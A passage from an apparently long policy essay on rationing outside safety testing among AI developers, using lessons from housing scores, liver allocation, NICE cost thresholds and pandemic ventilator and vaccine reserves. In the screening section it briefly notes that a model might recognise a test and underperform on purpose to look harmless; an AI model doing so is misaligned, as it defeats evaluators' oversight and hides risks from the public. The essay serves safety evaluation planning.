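Under the developer weights, the first blocks at C, D, B and A score 24, 21, 20 and 12, and a second block at C also scores 12. The sixth block goes to D, where a second block scores 10.5, rather than to B, where it scores 10. It averts only 3.5 units of harm at D but would have averted 10 at B, so the allocator gives up 6.5 units to favour a smaller company.

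This outcome depends heavily on D's weight. If the weight is below about 2.86 (10 divided by 3.5), the block goes back to B, which restores the unweighted division. Above that, D keeps exactly two blocks until its weight reaches about 6.86, when a third block at D would outrank A's only block. A small change in the weight can therefore move a whole block if it crosses a threshold, but changes between the two thresholds have no effect. The shift would be more gradual if the allocator could divide testing into single weeks.

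E gets no testing in any of these divisions. Its first block averts 1 unit and competes with D's second, so E would need a weight above 10.5 to get any. Even a weight of 3 for small companies doesn't help E, which has an ordinary chatbot. That is probably the right result, because testing E could avert so little harm.

### European rules that favour small firms

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to give small and medium-sized companies priority access to regulatory sandboxes if the companies have an office or branch in the EU and meet the entry conditions. In a sandbox, companies develop and test AI systems before selling them, with supervision and guidance from the authorities. The Act also requires lower fees for small and medium-sized companies that need a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk AI system must pass before sale. The reduction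 depends on the company's size and market, among other things.

Neither rule is a weight in the prioritarian sense. Priority access puts eligible small companies ahead of large ones without comparing how much each would benefit. In the running example, if D and E could each claim two blocks before anyone else, the last two would go to B and C, and testing would avert 48 units of harm instead of 73. This matters less in a sandbox, because much of the benefit is legal guidance for the company itself, and a large company can afford lawyers.

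Lower fees, like those for medical devices, help small companies pay for assessments but don't increase the number of assessors. The Act's rules also don't reserve independent evaluators of general-purpose models for small developers.

### Housing by vulnerability score

Public agencies that put the worst off first usually have to rank people by need. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies how Los Angeles County allocates housing to homeless people. The county then had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units. People who wanted housing answered a questionnaire that scored their vulnerability from 0 to 17. Case managers used the score to recommend permanent housing with support services for those with severe needs, or rapid rehousing, a lighter programme, for those with moderate needs.

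In 2018 a committee of the Los Angeles homelessness authority reported that the system seemed to match Black and white people with housing at equal rates, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. Jo and colleagues prove that prioritizing people by a vulnerability score usually leaves outcomes unequal across groups, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score face the same risk regardless of group.

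An invented example shows why. Two groups each have 90 homeless people. Without help, people with a high vulnerability score have a 20 per cent chance of finding and keeping a home, and people with a low score have an 80 per cent chance. The first group has 30 high scorers and the second has 60, so without help 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would end up housed. The agency has 90 homes and gives one to every high scorer, which raises their chance of staying housed to 50 per cent. Now 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second end up housed. The gap has halved, but it would close only if a home raised the high scorers' chance to 80 per cent.

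The score correctly predicts how people would fare without a home, but not how much a home would help them. Jo and colleagues show that an agency that also considers this benefit can narrow the gap between groups at least as much as one that uses only the score, and sometimes more. However, it may have to pass over some of the most vulnerable people. Das similarly finds that helping the most vulnerable first often sacrifices more total benefit than helping those who would improve most.

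Unequal outcomes between groups show that a list of the most vulnerable people is not a complete rule for helping them. These outcomes do not by themselves refute prioritarianism, since a prioritarian cares about groups only because of the people in them. A vulnerability score for AI users would be incomplete in the same way. An allocator could treat equally vulnerable users alike and still leave one developer's users in much more danger, because testers achieve less at that developer.

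A recommendation also has no effect if someone else blocks it. Caseworkers in Los Angeles described Black people who had a recommendation for housing but could not find a landlord who would accept them. AI developers can block a recommendation in a similar way by refusing testers access.

### Who sets the weights

The prioritarian formula does not specify whether D's weight should be 2 or 3, and that choice determines where a block of testing goes. Health services have the same difficulty when they give extra weight to treatments for severe illness. Developers would lobby for favourable weights, and an official could choose a weight to justify an allocation they had already decided on.

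One response is to ask the people affected. Das describes a system in which stakeholders build computer models of their own views, and the models then vote on how to allocate a resource. The voting could include people exposed to AI systems as well as developers, though Das warns that learning from people's judgements can preserve their prejudices.

People also don't need to agree on exact weights. In the running example, giving D a weight of 3 or 6 leads to the same division. An allocator can publish the range of weights that leads to each division, so that people argue only about differences that would change the division. Fixing the weights before anyone knows which developers will benefit would be even fairer.

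The allocator should also keep the weights separate from its estimates of harm. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism, since one could build the extra weight into the measure of well-being and then add up the results. Adler and Holtug answer that the measure of well-being must be plausible in its own right, before anyone applies a moral rule to it. In practice, if an allocator reported D's preventable harm as 42 units instead of 14 with a weight of 3, readers would mistake a preference for small companies for evidence that D was dangerous.

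### Whether small firms need testers

A small company may deserve public help even if it should not be assigned scarce testers. A government could give it money, computing power or a set of standard tests to run itself. E would probably gain more from standard tests than from four weeks of a specialist's time, and the specialist could then test a more dangerous model.

Supporters of developer weights can reply that money is of little use when every good tester is busy, so a small company without contacts among evaluators may need a reserved place. This is a fair point about D, but D already gets a block under the unweighted rule because of its 14 units of preventable harm. That figure counts the harm left after D's own testing, so it already reflects D's lack of staff, and a weight of 3 for the same lack would count it twice.

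D's estimate may be too low. That is a reason to test D early, but it doesn't justify multiplying the benefits by 3 once the testers know how dangerous D is.

### Rewarding weak in-house testing

Weights can also discourage a company from doing its own testing. Suppose D has a weight of 3 only because it employs no testers. It receives two free blocks, which reduce its preventable harm from 14 units to 3.5. If D hired testers who halved the harm to 7 units, and its weight then fell to 1, it would receive no outside testing. D would have higher costs and a more dangerous model than if it had hired no one.

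The unweighted rule also gives companies an incentive to leave testing to outsiders, but D would end up with 7 units of harm whether or not it hired. With the weight, hiring is worse for safety than not hiring.

The allocator can remove most of this effect by basing the weight on something a company would not change just to get free testing, such as its total revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. D would then keep its weight of 3 after hiring testers. One block would go to D, reducing its harm from 7 units to 3.5, and the other would go to B. D's model would be as safe as if D had relied entirely on outsiders. D would still have to pay its testers, so the allocator might also require some in-house testing before giving a company any extra weight.

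Companies may also misstate the facts that determine their weights. Das cites reports that people in Los Angeles gave false answers to improve their housing scores, and research showing that later audits can encourage honest answers. Revenue is fairly easy to audit, but a developer's description of its users is harder to check. A company that wanted free testing could exaggerate how many of its users were poor or ill.

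Kuppler and colleagues note that priority, like sufficiency, does not take responsibility into account. This is a serious objection to weights for developers, since a company may be short of testers because it spent its money on an early launch. It is a weak objection to weights for the people exposed.

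## What the rationing of health care shows

Hospitals and health services have long had to choose between urgency, total benefit and waiting time when rationing care. They have recorded many of the results, which show how such rules work once patients, doctors and companies have reasons to get around them.

### Eight principles, none enough alone

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight simple principles, in four families, for allocating organs, vaccines, intensive care beds and the like. They leave out ability to pay, which they do not consider a plausible option for life-saving treatment. The table adds each principle's nearest equivalent in outside testing.

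| Family | Principle | Main objection | Verdict | Nearest equivalent in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Ignores how much each person would gain | Include | A random draw among developers |
| Treating people equally | First come, first served | Favours the rich and well connected | Exclude | Testing whoever asks first |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Ignores people who will be just as ill later | Exclude | Testing for the most exposed users first, however little it helps them |
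| Favouring the worst off | Youngest first | Puts infants before adolescents | Include | None |
| Maximising benefits | Most lives saved | Ignores how long each person has already lived | Include | Averting the most harm |
| Maximising benefits | Most life-years saved | Ignores who gets the extra years | Include | Averting the most harm, counting how long a test stays useful |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | Invites abuse in deciding whose work matters | Include in some emergencies | Testing a base model that others build on |
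| Social usefulness | Reciprocity | Requires intrusive inquiries | Include for a few people who made serious sacrifices | Favouring developers that shared their findings |

Persad and colleagues distinguish insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something morally relevant but can be combined with other principles. A flawed principle lets something irrelevant determine who gets care, such as the wealth that helps some patients reach the front of a queue, and makes any system that includes it flawed too.

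None of the eight principles is sufficient alone. A lottery might pick someone who would gain four months over someone who would gain 40 years. Even the two ways of maximising benefits can conflict. If doctors can save either one 20-year-old for 60 years or three 70-year-olds for ten years each, choosing the 20-year-old saves more years of life, but choosing the 70-year-olds saves more lives.

Persad and colleagues' most contentious verdict is against treating the sickest first. Suppose a liver goes to the patient who is most ill today, and a healthier patient with a progressive disease deteriorates next year, when there is no liver to spare. The second patient may end up worse off than the first ever was. They argue that if the shortage is permanent, how ill someone is today is morally arbitrary. This is a good argument against using urgency alone, but a weaker one against giving urgency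 some weight, because the healthier patient has a better chance of living until the next liver arrives.

"Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" proposes a "complete lives system", which combines priority for younger people, saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and a lottery. People between about 15 and 40 would have the best chance of treatment. In public health emergencies, the system also gives priority to people who can help save others. Much of this depends on patients' ages, so the details are of little use for allocating outside testing among AI developers. The method is more useful, because it requires allocators to say which principles they combine and why they reject the others.

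### Livers and the score of urgency

Until 2002, American doctors sorted patients who needed a liver into a few broad classes of severity and ranked those within each class by waiting time. As the list grew, each class filled with people in very different conditions. *Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan* (Freeman, Wiesner and colleagues, 2004) explains that waiting time had no correlation with these patients' risk of dying.

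Hospitals could influence both criteria by putting patients on the list years early to build up waiting time, and by moving patients into intensive care, which put them ahead of everyone outside it. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* cites newspaper reports that some of the University of Illinois' intensive care patients spent weekends at home, and that one was in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, fined the university $2 million.

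In February 2002 the United States replaced the classes with a score, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts the risk of death within three months. It uses three blood measurements: bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail; and the INR, which rises as blood takes longer to clot. The original formula was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

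with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores 15. If the creatinine doubles to 2, the score rises to 22. Waiting time now only breaks ties between patients with the same score and blood group.

This gives the worst off nearly absolute priority. Within the same area, a patient who scores 30 comes before one who scores 25, even if the second would live longer with the new liver. The system's designers chose to define need as the risk of death within three months (Freeman 2004, *Mortality risk versus other endpoints*). Someone with early liver cancer may need a transplant badly and still score low, so hospitals can apply for extra points. In the first year, 23 per cent of livers from deceased donors went to patients with extra points for cancer.

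Registrations fell by 12 per cent in that year, probably because patients no longer gained by joining the list early. Transplants from deceased donors rose by 10.2 per cent, partly because surgeons used a larger share of available livers. The rate at which patients died or became too ill for surgery fell by only 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), and it rose slightly among Black patients. Freeman and colleagues still considered the overall fall encouraging, because patients on the list were sicker than before.

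Later reports were more favourable. *Liver and intestine transplantation* (2004), a review of national data, found fewer deaths before transplants and no increase in deaths after them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Liver allocation system lowers death rates* (2007) also reported fewer deaths on the waiting list. These are all comparisons over time, so other improvements in care may explain some of the difference.

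The score clearly reduced one kind of gaming. Snyder found that far fewer patients were in intensive care when they received their transplants after the reform, with the largest falls where several hospitals competed. But there was no evidence that the earlier gaming had changed who received livers. Competing hospitals had apparently each used intensive care to move their own sickest patients up the list, and their efforts cancelled out, so the main harm was the wasted intensive care.

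Germany's experience shows how much the results of the same rule depend on supply. Germany adopted MELD in 2006, and *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that waiting-list mortality across Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, fell from 20 per cent in 2002–2005 to 10 per cent in 2007. Livers then became scarcer. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, transplants fell from 139 in 2005 to 68 in 2012, and the average recipient's score rose from 15.8 to 20.1. Five-year survival fell from 79.9 to 60.3 per cent, according to *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival*, and the ratio of waiting-list deaths to active patients nearly doubled across Germany. The score was not the only cause, because German surgeons were also accepting a larger share of donors, probably including poorer livers. But when organs are very scarce, treating the sickest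 first gives each organ to someone less likely to survive, while the patients passed over get sicker until they also need a transplant urgently.

*Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) describes several corrections that American officials have made to the score. In 2016 they added blood sodium, which improved the score's predictions. They also found that creatinine understated kidney damage in women, who could receive up to 2.4 points fewer than men with similar kidney function. A new version corrected for this in July 2023, 21 years after the score came into use. The extra points for cancer patients had proved too generous, so these patients now wait six months before receiving them.

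Geographic differences were harder to correct. In 2018 six patients sued to end the boundaries that kept most livers near their donors, and from February 2020 hospitals offered livers to the sickest patients within about 575 miles. Two years later the national median score at transplant was unchanged at 28, and hospitals were discarding more livers. The Markup's *How a group of health executives transformed the liver transplant system* (2023) found that Alabama performed 56 fewer transplants in 2021 than before the change, a fall of 44 per cent. Fewer people in poorer states get on the waiting list, so a rule that compares only listed patients can send those states' livers elsewhere.

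Another rule encouraged hospitals to avoid the patients the score favoured. From 2007, Medicare judged transplant centres partly on their patients' one-year survival. MedCity News (2016) reported that the share of patients whom centres considered too ill or unsuitable for a transplant then rose by 16 per cent. Some of these patients may have had little to gain from surgery, but excluding them also protected the centres' results.

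### England's limit on the price of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years at half that quality. To estimate quality, NICE prefers a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. It converts the answers into a number using the public's judgements of how bad each state of health would be.

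NICE then divides a medicine's extra cost by its extra QALYs. If a drug costs £14,000 more than existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs, it costs £35,000 per QALY. Until April 2026, NICE normally accepted a medicine below £20,000 per QALY and refused one above £30,000. In between, it also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026).

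The purpose of the limit is to produce the greatest total benefit, even though it looks like a threshold. The NHS has to give up some other care to fund each new medicine. If the limit matches what the NHS pays to produce a QALY elsewhere, every medicine NICE accepts should add at least as much health as it displaces. The allocator in the running example used the same reasoning when comparing the last block of testing at each developer.

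NICE has probably set the limit too high for this purpose. *Population-health impact of new drugs*, by Naci, Murphy and colleagues, covers the medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Euronews (2024) reported that these medicines gave 19.8 million patients about 3.75 million QALYs for £75.1 billion, and that the same money could have produced 5 million QALYs through other NHS services. That implies about £20,000 per QALY for the medicines and £15,000 for the other services. The figure for other services is a statistical estimate, and the researchers could not say which patients lost care.

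NICE has also given some patients extra weight. From 2009 it could pay about £50,000 per QALY for a drug that added at least three months to the lives of people expected to live less than two years. *NICE's new methods* cites estimates that drugs recommended under this end-of-life rule gave patients with late-stage cancer 12,401 QALYs a year between 2009 and 2011, and caused other patients to lose between 18,330 and 27,496 a year. The rule multiplied dying patients' benefits by about 1.7, which makes their gain worth about 21,100 QALYs. That falls within the range of estimated losses, so it is unclear whether the rule did more good than harm by its own weighting. NICE intended the rule for exceptional circumstances but applied it in 19 per cent of appraisals between 2011 and 2019.

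In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rule with weights for severity. Let Qh be the QALYs that people of the patients' age and sex can normally expect, and Qc the QALYs the patients can expect under current care. The absolute shortfall is Qh − Qc, and the proportional shortfall is (Qh − Qc)/Qh. NICE uses whichever gives the higher weight.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
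|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs |

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 who would normally live to 80 in full health. Their disease halves their quality of life and will kill them at 70, so they can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a shortfall of 35. But NICE discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the 25 to about 12 and the 60 to about 25. The shortfall is then about 13, and the patients get a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.7.

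The proportional measure matters most for older patients, who have few QALYs left to lose. Someone aged 75 might expect 6 QALYs in normal health but only 0.25 with a severe disease. The absolute shortfall is only 5.75 QALYs, but the proportional shortfall is 0.96, which gets the highest weight. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues report in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that, in NICE's past decisions, the absolute shortfall reached 18 QALYs only for patients under 20.

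The severity rule is a priority weight that jumps at set thresholds. A proportional shortfall of 0.94 gets a weight of 1.2 and one of 0.95 gets 1.7, so a small change in the estimate can raise the price NICE would accept by more than 40 per cent. The priority is not absolute, however. NICE applied a severity weight to Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that about 1,000 women could have received, and still refused it because of its price.

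NICE chose the cut-offs and weights largely to keep costs the same as under the old rule. The new rule would have given an average weight of 1.116 across 464 decisions made before the change, and the actual average across 91 decisions afterwards was 1.125. Matching the old rule's cost doesn't show that 1.7 is the right weight for severe disease, and the old rule may already have displaced too much care. A survey described in OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that the public would start giving priority at much lower levels of severity than NICE does, which would displace still more care from other patients.

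In December 2025 NICE announced that the ordinary limit would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, the first formal increase since NICE was created in 1999. The rise was part of a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE could make the change only after the health secretary directed it to, and the new limit took effect in April 2026. With the highest severity weight, the NHS can now pay up to £59,500 per QALY.

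Ministers raised NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold to settle a trade dispute, although nothing suggested that other NHS care had become less effective. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate made in November by the drug industry's trade body. That estimate leaves out the patients who lose other care. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (Edwards, 2026) puts the cost of the deal at around £3 billion and cites research suggesting that the same money spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, or one for about £4,900.

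### Ventilators in the pandemic

In March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy had more patients with failing lungs than they could treat in intensive care, and hospitals elsewhere prepared for similar shortages. Putting the sickest first could have led to many more deaths. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for 20 days. The sickest patients each need one for all 20 days, which raises their chance of survival from zero to 20 per cent. Less severely ill patients need one for ten days, which raises their chance from 10 to 60 per cent. Treating the sickest would save two people on average, while treating the others would save ten, because each ventilator could serve two patients and would help each of them more.

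Most guidelines therefore tried to save the most lives. The Italian society of intensive care doctors advised giving priority to the patients most likely to benefit and said hospitals might need an age limit. A widely copied policy from the University of Pittsburgh gave patients points for failing organs and for other illnesses likely to shorten their lives, and put those with the fewest points first. Emanuel, who had co-written the 2009 survey of principles, led a group that recommended saving the most lives and life-years, with priority for health workers and a random choice between patients with similar prospects. In a 2020 collection of 26 American hospital policies, 25 considered expected benefit and about a third included a lottery.

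Doctors thus gave livers to the sickest patients first, but gave ventilators first to patients with better prospects. Das suggests the priorities differed because putting the sickest first on an organ list reassures people that society will not abandon them, even if other patients would gain more. In a short emergency, the loss of life from doing so may be too large to accept. The reassurance matters less for AI developers, but their users could reasonably want it.

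The guidelines relied on predictions that turned out to be poor. Many used the SOFA score, which doctors had developed to describe organ failure in patients with severe infections. In a 2021 study of 675 ventilated COVID-19 patients, the score distinguished survivors from those who died with an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital that followed the score strictly would have saved fewer lives than its policy was meant to save.

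Some guidelines also treated disability as a sign of poor prospects. In March 2020 NICE told doctors to use a frailty scale when deciding who should enter intensive care. The scale rated people partly on how much help they needed in daily life, so a healthy young adult with a learning disability could appear frail. After disability groups objected, NICE changed the guideline within days so that the scale no longer applied to younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

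A rule for who gets a ventilator first achieves little if that patient keeps it indefinitely. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, doctors were to reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours and could give the ventilator to someone else if a patient was not improving. Most American hospitals never formally put such policies into effect, so although the pandemic shows which rules the experts chose, there is little evidence of how many lives those rules would have saved.

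### Where developers differ from patients

Treatment is usually meant to help the patient who receives it, whereas testing a developer mostly protects other people. A lottery among patients gives each life an equal chance, but a lottery among developers does not, because some developers have far more users than others. An adult who refuses a liver transplant accepts the risk personally, while a developer that refuses testers leaves its users and the public exposed.

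Vaccination is a closer parallel, because vaccinating one person can protect others. Some plans for an influenza pandemic give the first doses to the workers who make the vaccine, so that everyone else can get it too. Persad and colleagues call this reasoning instrumental value and would allow it only in some public health emergencies. In outside testing, the same reasoning is the usual basis for choosing one developer over another.

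Patients also have little control over how many treatments they need, while a developer can increase its need for testing by releasing more models. Suppose the allocator promised one block to every model, and B released four versions of its chatbot. With one model each from A, C, D and E, the allocator would need eight blocks but has only six. Versions that share most of their faults should therefore count as one model. Transplant hospitals resemble developers more than patients do, because they compete with one another and supply the information that determines their place in the queue.

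The comparison with transplants is also imperfect, because a successful transplant usually takes a patient off the waiting list for years, while a developer may change its model a month after a test and need another one. Kidney dialysis is a better parallel for outside evaluators who work inside a company, since patients need it repeatedly. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose who would receive dialysis, and they considered social worth as well as health. Critics objected that the committees favoured parents and churchgoers. An AI allocator might similarly favour respected companies, and an open-ended assignment would prolong that mistake.

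Medical methods still apply when benefits are short-lived, because a QALY accounts for how long a benefit lasts. If a test at one developer averts 10 units of harm a month but the developer replaces the model after one month, the test averts 10 units in total. A test at another developer that averts 4 units a month for six months averts 24. An allocator that compared only monthly figures would choose the wrong developer. Some improvements, such as a repair to a company's monitoring system, remain useful after the company replaces the model, so their benefits should be counted over a longer period.

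The most serious difference is that doctors can often measure need before they treat it. The blood tests for MELD are cheap and don't use up livers, and researchers could check the score against thousands of recorded deaths. Even so, MELD underestimated women's need for two decades. For AI models, outside testing is itself the main way to find out how much outside testing a model needs, so measuring need uses up some of the capacity being rationed. There are also no records of AI catastrophes to check a formula against. A precise urgency score for AI models would therefore be much less reliable than MELD.

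### Lessons that survive

An allocator could still use broad categories, but the history of liver allocation shows that the tie-break can end up deciding who is served. If the allocator placed A, B and C in one high-risk class and then served whoever applied first, the developer with the best-prepared staff would usually be tested first. The allocator would do better to rank developers within the class by how much harm a test could avert, and to draw lots when the estimates are too close to separate.

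NICE's experience suggests that an allocator should publish what each decision displaces. When NICE accepts a new medicine, it usually cannot identify the patients who lose care, so the people who gain are much easier to see. An AI allocator with only a few developers could identify who loses. If it gave B a third block, it could announce that D would go without a test and estimate the resulting harm to D's users. Companies lobbying for a larger share would then have to argue openly against protecting another developer's users.

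New York's approach to ventilators would also suit long assignments, such as Apollo's four months inside OpenAI. An allocator could review such an assignment after the first month and ask whether a second month would prevent more harm there than elsewhere. Unlike a ventilator, a team that moves needs time to learn how the new company works, so the reviews should not be too frequent.

The rise in patients whom transplant centres declared too ill for a transplant is a warning for anyone who funds evaluators. If funders judged an evaluator by whether the models it had tested later caused harm, it could improve its record by testing E's ordinary chatbot instead of D's biology tool. Comparing results with each model's expected risk would help, but Medicare already compared each centre's survival rate with its expected rate, and centres still removed more patients from their waiting lists.

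Medical allocators could correct their scores because they recorded both their predictions and what happened to patients. AI allocators can start a similar record without waiting for a catastrophe. Before each test, they could write down how many serious faults they expect outsiders to find and how much harm fixing those faults would avert, then compare these estimates with what the testers found. If the estimates for small biology companies were consistently too low, the allocator could correct them in the next round. Liver patients waited 14 years for the first major revision of their score, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

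## Rules that combine floors, weights and chance

### A short test for everyone

Doctors can rank thousands of liver patients because the three blood tests behind the score are cheap. Whoever allocates outside testing could similarly give every developer a short test and save full tests for those whose results cause concern.

European law already requires EU regulators to be proportionate in what they demand when they make developers evaluate the systemic risks of their models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for tests of AI models. Its two lead authors wrote in a personal capacity, but they work at the European Commission's AI Office, which held the workshops behind the article.

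An evaluation is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable evaluation gives the regulator enough information about the risk. Its tasks should resemble real conditions, detect changes in the model's ability, concern the particular risk and follow sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes computing and staff time, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns.

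Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three sets of tests. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so it is cheap to run but much easier than a real attack. A model that fails it is therefore unlikely to carry out a real attack, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most reliable results and appears to cost the most.

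HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can all be necessary, because each can provide a level of information that the other two don't provide as cheaply. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk.

The right balance also depends on the developer's size, since a test that barely burdens a large company could occupy all of a small company's engineers. But a lighter test does not make a small company's model safer. Mougan and colleagues partly guard against this problem. They would consider how far a company had brought its constraints on itself, and would give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident in their risk estimate. For D, the small biology company, size might justify a lighter method of testing but would rarely justify stopping early.

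The article is about burdens on developers, but the same sequence can also save testers' time. Suppose ten small companies like E replace E in the running example, so that there are fourteen developers. A floor of one block each would need fourteen blocks, but only six exist. The allocator could instead use one block for short screens of the ten small companies, with about two days for each.

If all ten are harmless, the other five blocks go to A, B and C and avert 66 units of harm. If one of the ten has 80 units of preventable harm, the allocator can give it two blocks and A, B and C one each, which averts 108 units. Without the screens, the allocator would avert 73 units in either case and would never learn about the dangerous company. Screening therefore averts more harm on average if the chance of such a company among the ten is above one in six. That threshold is equivalent to a chance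 of less than 2 per cent for each company.

These figures assume that the screen is always right and averts no harm itself. If it caught a dangerous model only half the time, the chance would have to be above one in three. A false alarm would also send a full block to a company like E, where it averts 1 unit of harm, instead of to C, where it would have averted 8. But a screen that exposed a few easy faults would avert some harm itself, which would partly make up for the capacity it uses.

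That loss would fall on D, because the screens would use tester-weeks from its block. If the allocator could divide the remaining 20 tester-weeks freely, D would keep about 1.5 of them. If the blocks can't be divided, the allocator should at least include D in the screening.

Two problems could make a quick screen much less useful. A model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose would look harmless, so evaluators would need to check for this even in a short screen. The best models may also pass every easy test. METR used to list finding new security flaws as something AI would probably do one day, and now notes that AI systems can do it. Every leading model would pass an easy cyber test and go on to full testing, so the screen would save time only among weaker models. As small companies build on stronger open models, the allocator will have to make the screen harder.

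### Pools with their own rules

Screening still leaves all the developers that need full tests in one queue. If a single ranking decides who gets every unit, an allocator cannot give a group priority for only some of them. Before the pandemic, officials in Minnesota and New York considered giving essential workers priority for ventilators but dropped the idea, largely because these workers might have used every ventilator in some places.

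Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, proposed a reserve system instead. The allocator divides q units into pools, with r₁ units in the first pool, r₂ in the second and so on, so that the pools add up to q. Each pool has its own ranking and its own rule about who is eligible. An acceptable allocation meets three conditions:

- Only eligible candidates receive units from a pool.
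- No unit stays idle while an eligible candidate has none.
- Nobody goes without while a lower-ranked candidate receives a unit from the same pool.

Each patient in this model needs one unit, but a developer can use several blocks of testing. The allocator can adapt the model by treating each block a developer could use as a separate candidate and ranking it by the harm it would prevent.

The order in which the allocator fills the pools can matter as much as their size. *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 100 intensive care beds, with 20 reserved for essential medical staff. Eighty staff and 120 other patients need a bed, and the two groups have the same spread of medical priority. Without a reserve, staff would get 40 beds. If the hospital fills the 80 open beds first, staff get 32 of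 them on medical priority and then take the 20 reserved beds, for a total of 52.

If the hospital fills the reserved beds first, they go to the 20 staff with the highest priority. Those staff would have got open beds anyway, and the remaining staff rank below many of the other patients. Staff therefore end up with 40 beds, the same number as without a reserve. Filling a reserve first guarantees a group a minimum share, rather than adding to its share as filling it last would.

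The same thing happens in the running example if the allocator reserves three blocks for C, D and E. If it fills the reserved pool first, two blocks go to C and one to D. The open blocks then go to B, A and B again, and testing averts 73 units, the same as with no reserve. If it fills the open pool first, B, C and A get one block each. The reserved blocks then go to C, D and C again, and the total falls to 67 because C's third block averts only 4 units, while a second block for B would have averted 10.

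An allocator can make a reserve system easy to check by publishing each pool's cut-off, which is the lowest-ranked candidate that received a unit from that pool. If the reserved pool were filled first, the cut-offs would be 7 units of harm averted in the reserved pool and 10 in the open pool. A could then see that its second block, which would have averted 6, missed the open pool's cut-off.

More than a dozen American states and other jurisdictions had used reserves for COVID-19 vaccines by May 2021. California set aside 40 per cent of its doses for the most disadvantaged quarter of communities and 20 per cent for each of the other quarters. These cases show that officials who disagreed about priorities could agree on pools, but not that the pools improved health. Most of this account comes from the researchers who designed and promoted the system.

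For AI, the allocator might divide the six blocks as follows.

| Pool | Blocks | Who is eligible | How the allocator ranks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 3 | A, B and C | Most harm averted |
| Small developers | 1 | D, E and similar companies | Short screens, then most harm averted |
| Uncooperative developers | 1 | Any developer that refuses testers proper access | People exposed, and how much testers can learn without permission |
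| Incidents | 1 | Any developer after a serious failure | Severity, and the risk of a repeat |

If no developer refuses access and nothing goes wrong, the allocator gives one block each to B, C, A and D from the first two pools. The other two blocks go to B and C, and the total is again 73 units. Reserves therefore do not reduce the total when the allocator can reassign unused blocks in time. If a developer does refuse access, the block used on it is worthwhile if it averts more than the 8 units that C's second block would have averted.

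Reassigning testers in time is harder than reassigning medicine. When Massachusetts reserved a fifth of its COVID-19 antibody treatments for patients from hard-hit areas, hospitals allocated doses once or twice a day and gave any unused reserved doses to other patients. An unused tester-week can't be recovered, so testers waiting for an incident should do work they can interrupt, such as building new tests. A pool reserved for incidents probably needs at least one block, because the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident took about four tester-weeks and the researchers still had too little time for all the material.

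The pool for uncooperative developers could tempt a company to refuse access if it would rather have a shallow test of its public model than a team in its offices. The allocator can reduce the temptation by not counting such a test towards any legal duty, and by stating in the report what the testers could not examine. It also needs a rule for which pool to use when a small company refuses access, because the company is eligible for two and, as with the hospital beds, the choice affects what is left for everyone else.

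### Drawing lots between equal claims

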